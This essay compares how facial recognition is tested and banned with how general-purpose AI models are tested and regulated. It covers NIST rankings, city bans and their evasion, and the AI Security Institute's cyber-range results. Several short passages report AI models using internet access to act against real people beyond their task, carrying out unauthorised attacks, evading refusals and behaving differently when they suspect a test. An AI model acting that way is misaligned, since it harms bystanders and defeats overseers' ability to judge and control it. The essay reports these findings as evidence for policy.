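The most obvious omission from these tests is bad photographs. When one of the best algorithms had to match pictures from a kiosk camera against visa photographs, it missed about 1 person in 30 rather than 1 in 500, and a kiosk is still a fairly easy setting. The picture that led police to Christopher Gatlin was much worse. Nobody has a large collection of such images with reliable names attached, so nobody can measure error rates on them very precisely. In the 2023 police test, retrospective searches ranked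 the right person first every time, but the photographers had usually retaken any blurred pictures.

Users can also change the settings. The American Civil Liberties Union once ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software at the default threshold of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to police photographs. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. Both had a point, since a careful buyer would have raised the threshold, but someone in a hurry might never have known about the setting.

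Accuracy also depends on the gallery. Rite Aid filled its gallery with low-quality images, which probably added to its false matches. NIST says its one-to-many demographic figures don't generalise to other galleries, and it tests algorithms rather than the finished products customers buy.

An investigative search often has no threshold, and the software simply returns the 50 or so most similar faces. Grother and colleagues point out that the false positive rate is then 100% by definition, because a search for someone who isn't in the gallery still produces candidates. The outcome depends on whether the investigator rejects them, which the NIST report didn't measure. No accuracy test could account for the detective who thought a blurred suspect looked like Woody Harrelson and searched with the actor's photograph instead. Police errors of this kind contributed to several wrongful arrests.

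Defenders of laboratory tests reply that these are reasons to test more widely. NIST has long used webcam and border photographs as well as posed portraits, and *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes the test it ran on faces in video in 2024. NIST's 2019 report advised owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images. The two British forces did roughly that. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they already knew from NIST that their algorithm performed well and wanted to know how it behaved in use. Without a common test, buyers would have to rely on the seller's figures.

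The reply is convincing as a defence of testing. A laboratory score can cheaply rule out a poor algorithm before anyone uses it on the public, but it can't show that a particular police force will use a good algorithm well. Buyers or legislators make a mistake when they treat it as if it could.

### Two American laws that relied on tests

NIST's programme is voluntary, and Washington State tried to address this in a 2020 law. A state or local agency that uses facial recognition must require its supplier to provide an interface that lets independent testers check accuracy and compare results between groups. If the testers find a material and unfair difference, and share enough detail for the supplier to reproduce it, the supplier has 90 days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce it. Agencies must also test a system in operating conditions before using it for decisions with legal effects.

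The interface rule lets outsiders test the supplier's software without negotiating access, but it doesn't let them see which photographs the police feed into it. The rule also doesn't fund tests or require outsiders to run them, and testers need their own collection of labelled faces.

Virginia made test scores a condition for police use of facial recognition. A 2021 law had barred local and campus police from using the technology unless the legislature specifically authorised it. In 2022 the legislature replaced this near-ban with a list of permitted uses and a minimum standard for algorithms. To be approved, an algorithm must have achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% on a relevant set of photographs in a NIST report, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups.

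The statute's minimum true positive rate is easy to check, but it limits the wrong kind of error. It restricts missed matches, while the danger to an innocent person comes from false positives. An algorithm can reach a high true positive rate by using a low threshold, which produces more false positives. The largest demographic gaps are also in false positives, and the law does not define "minimal" numerically.

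The standard has also become easy to pass. In the spring 2026 results, Iris ID's product ranked only 112th for comparing border photographs, yet its true positive rate was nearly 99% (it missed 1.08% of genuine matches) at a threshold that let through one false match in a million. More than a hundred algorithms can meet the standard on that kind of photograph, so it will exclude only the weakest products. The law's main effect on deployment was to let police use the technology again, although it also limited what they could use it for.

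### Whether testing changed what happened

Testing probably improved the algorithms. Klare told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce differences between racial groups. But across successive versions, some developers greatly narrowed the relative gap between groups within two or three years, while for others it stayed the same or grew. Overall accuracy would also have risen without NIST, because deep learning transformed the field during the same period. The *Gender Shades* follow-up is stronger evidence because it at least offers a comparison.

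The effect on buyers is easier to see. The Home Office chose Idemia's algorithm for a new national face-matching service in a competition that considered bidders' results in the Home Office's own tests. Kent Police (2026) listed NIST results from July 2022, provided by the supplier during procurement, as evidence for an equality assessment of live cameras. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertises its first places in NIST's rankings and tells customers that, because of its fairness results, they can be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. No ranking can guarantee compliance, which also depends on how the customer uses the product.

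In Britain, the best-known police test helped restart deployments. The Metropolitan Police said the 2023 results had given them the confidence to resume live facial recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. South Wales Police did the same, and their chief constable said the study confirmed that the force's use of the technology did not discriminate (Perala, 2023). That claim is broader than the study's finding, which was that there was no statistically significant difference at certain settings.

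In one clear case, a test stopped a deployment, at least for a while. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after academics found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, March 2026). The disparity was in correct identifications, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, so a Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be identified than a white person on it. The force said it believed an update to the algorithm had fixed this. By 20 March it was preparing to start again with the new software and revised policies, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026).

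Essex's supplier was the Israeli company Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), published that same month, used the video from 2022. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software detected 89% of wanted people and wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. It detected Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), though the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The police control the threshold, which can determine whether the system passes. At 50, the laboratory judged the system not equitable with that watchlist because false alerts for the worst-affected group exceeded 1 in 1,000.

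The Essex test changed what the force did, but it came late. Big Brother Watch (2026) said it had warned almost a year earlier that the force hadn't checked its algorithm's accuracy, and that the cameras had scanned 2.5 million people in the meantime. Essex Police (2026) had US government test results from 2022, again provided by the supplier, but those couldn't show how its own cameras would perform in Essex. The UK government now proposes a legal duty to test. That duty would have made the most difference in Essex if it had applied before the first van went out.

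## Testing general-purpose models

Governments test general-purpose models too, sometimes before release. NIST's face recognition programme independently tests algorithms on photographs the developers never see, scores them on a common metric, accepts repeated submissions and publishes a ranking. Virginia's law added a pass mark. Tests of frontier models have most of these features, but usually in a weaker form.

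### Who does the testing

The closest equivalent to NIST's face laboratory is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023. It says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware.

By November, the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings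 to suit the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

Testers of general-purpose models also need more from developers than NIST's face testers do. To find out what a model can do, they may want an unreleased version without its usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply. A tester that publishes an embarrassing result might worry that the developer will withhold its next model. That doesn't seem to have happened in Britain so far. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published an unflattering finding about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and in November it still tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release.

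Developers also test their own models and publish the results in system cards, long documents that accompany a release. Some bring in outside testers. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on tests of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a report by METR, an outside evaluator, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outside testing is better than a company evaluating its own models, but the company can still choose the tester.

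### Fresh questions and comparable scores

Secret test data matter even more for general-purpose models than for face recognition. Developers train these models on a large share of the public web, so a published test and its answers can end up in the training data. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze, reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer security skills, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since the newer problems may have been harder, but the perfect score was still a poor guide to how the model would do on new problems.

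Governments can produce secret tests. In July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Its design is the closest to that of the facial recognition tests. But tests for general-purpose models become too easy, and a test that every new model solves can't be used to tell them apart. NIST can keep using its millions of portraits because the best facial recognition algorithms still make mistakes on them. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

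Common metrics exist for particular skills. The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's earlier simulated networks, breaks an attack into 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Because other models faced the same network, their results are comparable. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite works similarly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

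Agreeing on a metric for how a model behaves is much harder. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The AI Security Institute found that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a type of unauthorised attack more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be right, because the two organisations used different scenarios, and nobody has settled which scenarios fairly represent a model's behaviour. If two laboratories disagreed like this about a face recognition algorithm, they could probably find the reason by comparing thresholds and photographs.

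### Repeat tests, rankings and pass marks

A face recognition developer can send NIST a new version every four months. The AI Security Institute also tests successive models, but its programme is easier to interrupt because a general-purpose model, unlike a face recognition algorithm, can harm people outside the laboratory during a test. The institute says that in one exercise it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In a small number of runs, models used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*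 (2026).

No published ranking of frontier models matches NIST's ranking of facial recognition algorithms. The British institute publishes results under the models' names, but not for every developer on every test. The American centre now publishes little, if anything. System cards often compare a new model with the same company's previous one, which helps a customer decide whether to upgrade but not which company to buy from.

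The nearest thing to a pass mark is a threshold in a company's own safety policy. In its system card of 17 November 2026, OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models in "Critical", its policy's top tier for cyber capability. A higher tier means a model could do more damage, but even the top tier doesn't bar it from sale. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader help with security work, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Virginia's legislature set the standard and left NIST to measure the algorithms, whereas OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and decided what should follow, although the British institute's results supported the rating.

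### The December 2026 cyber test

Those results came from a test called Zero Energy, the closest a government has come to a NIST-style test of a dangerous ability. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The institute planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one.

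Each model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. It started without login credentials and had no internet access or human help. The institute ran three OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards and published the results on 1 December. The times and costs below come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
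|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some headlines said that the model had won in five hours, but that figure describes only its fastest run.

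A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the result is very unlikely to be luck. But all twelve runs used the same network, Zero Energy, so they give a much better estimate of the model's success rate there than on company networks in general.

Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The range had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, so the result can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but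 less to search.

Other conditions could have made the models look weaker than they are, since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved their results. Thesis9 reports that the institute therefore calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The institute also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. A model that fails a test like this may still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. Even a model that failed all 12 attempts could have a true success rate as high as 22%.

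The test in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows convincingly that two models can break into a hardened network under these conditions. It doesn't measure how well OpenAI's safeguards work, because the models ran without them. It also doesn't compare them with other companies' models, which the institute expects to test later.

It is also unclear whether the test changed deployment. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched it within days. The company tightened the safeguards for the launch, but it may have planned to do so anyway. The test at least came before release, whereas Essex Police had scanned millions of faces before they learned of the problem with their cameras. Still, a few days would have left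 little time to fix anything serious.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure can prove

Zero Energy measured whether a model can do something. A customer or regulator may also want to know how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as giving dangerous medical advice. Testing for rare failures takes a very large number of trials.

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5%:

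(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. But a popular chatbot might answer 100 million requests, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

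The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Testers of facial recognition can get reasonably close to this. A passport gate always does the same job, and the tester can collect photographs there. Blurred police images are harder to sample, as NIST's experience shows, but the task is still to compare faces.

Nobody can draw a similar sample of everything people will ask a chatbot. Records of past conversations help, but they are private, and people find new uses for each new model. Failures may also cluster in a kind of request that the sample misses. Three thousand questions about homework and holiday plans would reveal little about how a model answers someone with chest pain. Adding 3,000 reworded versions of a single medical question wouldn't help much, because those trials wouldn't be independent.

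One solution is to test on many realistic tasks. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for GPT-6 Astra. If a model completed that many without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall to about 1 in 18,000, or roughly 5,600 failures in 100 million requests. That would be an improvement, but a software company's internal tasks may be very different from those of a hospital or a landlord.

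Averages are even less useful when people want to misuse a model, because they look for the requests that work. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers high-risk. But it shows why a high refusal rate may not stop a persistent person.

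### The model in the test and the model in use

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested and may act differently as a result, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Face matchers don't change their behaviour in this way. For a general-purpose model, a clean test record is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than the calculation above implies.

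A model's behaviour also depends on the tools and instructions the deployer gives it. The agents in the institute's August incident could act against real people because they had internet access. The institute turned that access off for Zero Energy. A test of a chatbot that can only write text is weak evidence of how the same model will behave once it can send emails and spend money. A model may also behave differently when a company tells it to finish every job without asking questions than when the company tells it to check first.

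Relins and Birks point out that an assessment of bias describes one version of a model, and that further training can change the pattern of bias in ways nobody can predict from the previous version. They add that there is no established basis for deciding how often to repeat the assessment. Repeating an old test helps less with general-purpose models than with face recognition, because it checks only the tasks in that test.

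A useful test report would record the model's version, tools, instructions and safeguards, and a regulator could require a new test when any of them changed substantially. This would be manageable for a police force with one facial recognition system, but much harder for a developer whose model is built into thousands of other companies' products, each with its own instructions.

### Turning dangers into defined tasks

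But regulators may not need to sample everything people ask. They could pick the few abilities that would do the most harm and turn each into a task with a checkable result. Zero Energy worked like this, since a model either gained control of the research systems or didn't. This approach restores much of what made face recognition easy to test. It can also give regulators a clear warning. According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete its expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

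This approach suits the gravest risks, where even Wang and colleagues would allow rules about the model itself. It works best for computer security, because a simulated network behaves much like a real one. It is harder for biological weapons, because no responsible tester would let a model help someone complete one. Testers must use substitutes, such as difficult questions or harmless laboratory work, and judge how far a high score indicates real danger.

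Someone also has to think of a danger before anyone can test for it, since a test for hacking won't show whether a model can help commit fraud. And a model's capabilities are only part of the risk, which also depends on whether people can get past the safeguards and whether the model would do harm without being asked.

Most everyday failures, such as a misleading summary, don't fit this approach. Even where a simple test of success exists, passing it may be weak evidence that the work is good. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who gave models programming tasks with automatic checks and found that code that passed was often still unfit for use. They also note that the British institute itself said in 2024 that evaluations couldn't yet give confident assurance that a system was safe.

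Capability tests can help a government decide which models need stronger safeguards or a delay before release, but they are much less useful to a police force that wants to know whether a model summarises witness statements fairly.

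## Banning a use: what happened in American cities

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police face searches, and about twenty cities and counties followed. A city with such a ban has to define what it forbids and notice when an officer does it anyway, but it doesn't have to measure error rates.

### What the bans forbid

San Francisco's ban applies to city departments, including the police, but not to shops, residents or federal agencies. The definitions in the City of San Francisco's *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2020) also exclude federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. Under the text as last amended in 2024, departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition on city-issued software or devices, or information obtained from it.

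A department may keep a face recognition result it didn't ask for if it logs receiving it in its annual surveillance report. It may also own a phone or program with built-in face recognition if staff need the other functions, can't delete the face recognition and never use it. A city phone that can unlock by face is therefore legal as long as the employee types in a code instead. Voters relaxed the surrounding rules in 2024, so police can now use other new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval, but the ban on face recognition remained in place.

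Other cities chose different limits. Austin's 2020 resolution covers city employees and any information they get from the technology, but the city manager can approve exceptions when someone is in imminent danger. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and software that other governments run. Portland, Oregon, went furthest by also banning facial recognition in restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public, unless another law requires it.

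The digital rights group EFF urges cities to ban employees from using both facial recognition software and information others obtain with it, since employees could otherwise ask someone else to run the search. Even with that clause, a city's ban can't bind an outside agency that runs the search. Only Congress could restrict federal agencies, and a bill that members revived in September 2026 would require Congress's explicit authorisation for federal biometric systems, according to Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

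### How many bans there are

The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically about the technology, including laws that set conditions on its use without banning it. The association represents companies that sell security products. In the *Washington Post*, MacMillan (2024) cited the association's count of 21 cities or counties and one state, Vermont, that had voted to prohibit police use.

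Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counts 15 states that limited police use of facial recognition at the end of 2024. In one of them, New Jersey, a court set the limit, not the legislature. Vermont has the only statewide ban, but Laperruque lists it among the states that allow searches for serious crimes, so the ban seems to have exceptions.

At least three bans have ended or been weakened. Virginia replaced its near-ban after a year, New Orleans loosened its ban after about nineteen months, and California let a ban on face recognition in police body cameras lapse in January 2023. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the change in attitudes to rising crime and lobbying by the technology's developers.

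### Searches by someone else

Early in 2021, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans. In six of the cities, officials said that police could still use results from state or federal agencies, private businesses or both. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought the department could accept such results, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the city's law forbade officers even to spend working time on them. The survey covered what officials believed the laws allowed, but didn't count how many searches police made.

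MacMillan's review of police records found that San Francisco officers asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches in 2020 and 2021, in robbery, assault and stabbing cases. None produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize the department.

Austin's officers had more success. They received at least 13 results from police in Leander, a suburb that subscribed to Clearview AI. The company has a database of billions of faces copied from social media and other websites. In at least six cases, Austin officers had explicitly asked for the search. Some results appeared to be matches, and two of the men identified were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article came out. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared that officer's name with each other.

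These numbers could be evidence of evasion. They are minimums, because San Francisco's came from the police department's own disclosure and Austin's from emails and confidential sources. Officers may also get a search without asking for one. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said police circulated pictures of suspects to other agencies, which might run a face search on their own initiative. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in 2020 a regional intelligence centre answered a San Francisco bulletin with a name from its face recognition software, and its director told The Markup that it searches whenever it gets an identification request. The police said officers had already recognised the suspect.

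Austin's numbers are also very small. Its 13 results came over about 20 months, or roughly 8 a year. Miami's police ran 2,500 searches in four years, or about 625 a year, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. If Austin's true figure were ten times as high, it would still be only about an eighth of Miami's.

But Miami may be the wrong comparison. When New Orleans let its police run facial recognition searches again, they made 15 requests in nine months, or 20 a year, in a much smaller city than Austin. Compared with that rate, the fall in Austin looks modest. San Francisco's ban may have ended little actual use, since the city's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

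Choosing between the two readings would require counts of the searches each department ran or requested in the years before its ban, and the same counts for similar cities without a ban. The counts should come from whoever ran the searches, since an officer who breaks a ban has good reason not to log the search. Without those counts, the most likely reading is that bans kept face searches from becoming routine but didn't stop determined detectives.

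### New Orleans: a ban, a reversal and a private network

New Orleans has the best-documented case of displacement. For years the city denied that its police used facial recognition, but emails that the ACLU of Louisiana (2020) obtained show that officers had been sending photographs to a state police centre since 2018. The police superintendent told the council that he hadn't known.

The New Orleans City Council banned facial recognition in December 2020 by six votes to one, as The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* (2020) reports. The ban covered searches through state and federal partners. It allowed evidence from facial recognition only if the city had neither requested the search nor known about it. The council removed an earlier draft's requirement for regular reports on the city's whole surveillance system.

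Crime then rose, and the mayor, the police and a coalition of businesses pressed for a reversal. Homicide reports in 2020 and 2021 were 67% higher than in the previous two years, according to Reuters. In July 2022 the council voted four to two to let police use facial recognition for 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). Two weeks later it required quarterly reports on every request. The council had also planned to make police get a judge's approval, but dropped the idea when the judges objected that they didn't know enough about the technology (The Lens, *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

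Under the new rules, detectives sent a still image to the state centre, where two examiners had to agree on a match. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) reports what happened to the first 15 requests:

- Police cancelled one and refused another, which concerned identity fraud.
- Eight of the remaining 13 searches found no match.
- Two of the five matches were bad.
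- In one case, police arrested a different man from the one the software had suggested.
- Two cases with a match were still open.

Officers also complained that the process was slow, and they had a faster option in Project NOLA, a crime-prevention nonprofit that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and other private buildings, about 200 of which can recognise faces. From early 2023, when one of these cameras matched a passer-by to someone on Lagarde's watchlist, an app sent the name and location to officers' phones.

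The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement. Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests, while the official route had led to one since October 2022. At least four people arrested with the network's help faced only nonviolent charges. Police included none of these cases in their mandatory reports to the council, and most of the arrest reports the newspaper examined didn't mention facial recognition.

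Some officials argued that police had broken no rule, because the city neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde. District attorney Jason Williams, who had helped write the 2020 ban as a councillor, compared Lagarde's calls to a tip from a neighbour looking out of a window. But officers often contacted Lagarde first. In one case, a detective sent him stills of a man suspected of snatching a phone. Project NOLA found clearer footage and a possible name, police got a warrant, and Lagarde put the man on the watchlist. A few days later, the cameras detected him and sent police an alert. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video.

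The newspaper began requesting records in February 2025. In April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts after a captain flagged them as a possible problem. The newspaper published its story in May. State and federal agencies kept receiving alerts, which Kirkpatrick called a "double standard", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own live system.

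Two New Orleans council members proposed an ordinance to authorise live facial recognition, with rules on reporting. Agaro (2025) objected in *Project Dystopia*, written for the privacy group EPIC, that police who had ignored modest limits shouldn't get wider powers, and wanted the 2020 ban restored. One of the sponsors withdrew the proposal in August 2025. His spokesperson said it needed more study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

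The suspension was only partial. In November 2025 Project NOLA restored officers' access to its video, which it had cut off in a separate dispute, but kept the face alerts off (Biometric Update, *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*). The next month Lagarde told NPR that the network still sent police "unsolicited" tips when it spotted someone they were looking for (*Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*).

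*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that show officers still sending Lagarde photographs that November so that he could find suspects. The police department dismissed complaints about this, saying that sending a photograph wasn't a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice was continuing in April 2026, which is plausible, but the emails stop in November.

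The 2022 rules were still city law in April 2026, and in August Project NOLA's website still advertised automatic face alerts, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The city has become warier of other police technology. In August the council ordered quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). In September the city turned down a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (2026).

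### What a city gives up

The official route produced only 13 searches and no arrests of a matched person in nine months, so New Orleans would have lost very little from it by keeping its ban. Losing Project NOLA's alerts might have mattered more. When ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, Project NOLA found two of them on its cameras within ten minutes of receiving their details, and police caught one, Axios reported that month. But nobody outside Project NOLA can check its figure of 34 arrests or tell how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

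Project NOLA has also said its cameras cut gun violence by 80% in one area with extremely high crime, according to The Tulane Hullabaloo's *New Orleans AI surveillance cameras*. Murder rates fell by 39% across New Orleans in 2024 and by 23% nationally, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without cameras. Crime also tends to fall after an exceptionally bad year, so an area picked because it was the worst will usually improve with or without cameras.

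A sounder study would compare cities that adopted facial recognition with similar cities that didn't. If murders fell by 30% in the first group and 23% in the second, the estimated effect would be a reduction of seven percentage points. This comparison could still mislead, because a city may adopt the technology when crime is at its worst, as New Orleans did, and hire officers or buy other equipment at the same time. A study that recorded only whether a city had the technology would also count New Orleans, with 13 searches, the same as Miami, with 2,500.

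Racial disparities in arrests are just as hard to attribute to facial recognition. All 15 of the first requests in New Orleans were for Black suspects. That shows whom police were looking for, but not whether the software changed whom they arrested. A researcher could test this by comparing how Black and white arrest rates changed in cities that adopted the technology and in cities that didn't. The early New Orleans data would add little, because no search led to the arrest of the person it matched.

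A ban also prevents some wrongful arrests, but only by the agencies it binds. New Orleans ordinances don't apply to the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jefferson Parish, which in 2022 used a false match to get a warrant for a man in Georgia. He spent about a week in jail.

### What made a ban enforceable

A ban works better when it covers a product that people can name and recognise. In November 2026 the council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, banned city use of Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras, according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). Anyone can see whether such a camera is back on its pole. The city's cameras had been off since August and the contract had expired, so the ban prevented their return rather than ending a current use.

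It also helps if the user is a public body. San Francisco's supervisors can demand an annual report from the police, and reporters can request a department's emails. Project NOLA isn't part of the government, so it doesn't have to disclose matches that might matter to a defendant, as New Orleans's chief public defender complained.

Enforcing a ban also requires a record of the searches. San Francisco's five requests became known because the police had to list them, and Austin's because officers had made them by email. Police in New Orleans had a reporting duty too, but they left out Project NOLA's alerts because they didn't count them as their own use of facial recognition. Even a good record achieves little without a penalty. San Francisco knew about the violations and took no action against the police department.

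### Forbidding a use of a general-purpose model

If a council banned its police from using general-purpose models to summarise witness statements, the ban would apply whichever model an officer chose, so the police couldn't avoid it by changing supplier. The council wouldn't need to measure the quality of the summaries, which is the hard part of testing. Officers could still use a chatbot for other tasks, such as translating a leaflet. And the police are a public body, with managers who could discipline officers for breaking the ban.

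But the council would struggle to detect violations. San Francisco could let employees carry phones with face recognition because unlocking a phone by face is a separate feature that they can leave off. A chatbot has no separate feature for summarising witness statements, which people do in the same text box they use to translate leaflets. An officer could use a chatbot on a personal phone and paste in the summary, which would look like any other typed summary. Or a colleague in another force could generate it for them, just as police in Leander ran searches for Austin.

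The council could require staff to use city accounts that log every request, and pay someone to read a sample. That would catch careless violations and deter officers who might have to explain in court how they wrote a document. It wouldn't catch staff who use their personal phones. For public bodies, this is probably still worthwhile, since even a ban that some staff evade can stop a practice from becoming standard. A ban offers much less protection against a fraudster at home, who has no employer to check the logs and is already breaking the law.

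### Forbidding a model

A ban on a particular model is easier to enforce when the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet, because one company can switch it off. The US government came close to such a ban in June 2026 with its export control order against two Anthropic models. A ban of this kind makes most sense when the danger comes from what the model can do for any user. A result like GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened network in the British government's test might justify one.

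Banning a model also deprives everyone of its harmless uses. A police force that gives up face searches keeps its other software, but a hospital that loses a model may lose the tool it uses for translations, computer code and appointment letters. A developer could also evade a ban on a named model by releasing a slightly altered version. The law would therefore have to define the banned model by its abilities, which are hard to measure, or by the amount of computation used to train it, which is a poor guide to its abilities.

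Open-weight models are even harder to ban. The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. Relins and Birks ran Llama 3 this way, and their copy would have kept working even if a government had then ordered Meta to withdraw the model. A ban on a hosted model might also increase the danger it was meant to reduce, because some users could switch to downloaded models, where no company watches for misuse or suspends accounts.

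Supporters of a ban can reply that the substitute may be less capable. If some hosted models can break into a hardened network and no downloadable model can, banning those hosted models protects people, at least until the downloadable ones catch up. The case for a ban therefore depends largely on how far behind the downloadable models are. A government that wants to ban a model should test its likely substitutes too.

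### Pausing development

The city bans stopped some people from using an existing technology, whereas a pause on developing more capable models would try to stop anyone from creating them. A pause is attractive when the possible harm is irreversible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. It would also give testers time to replace tests that have become too easy for the models.

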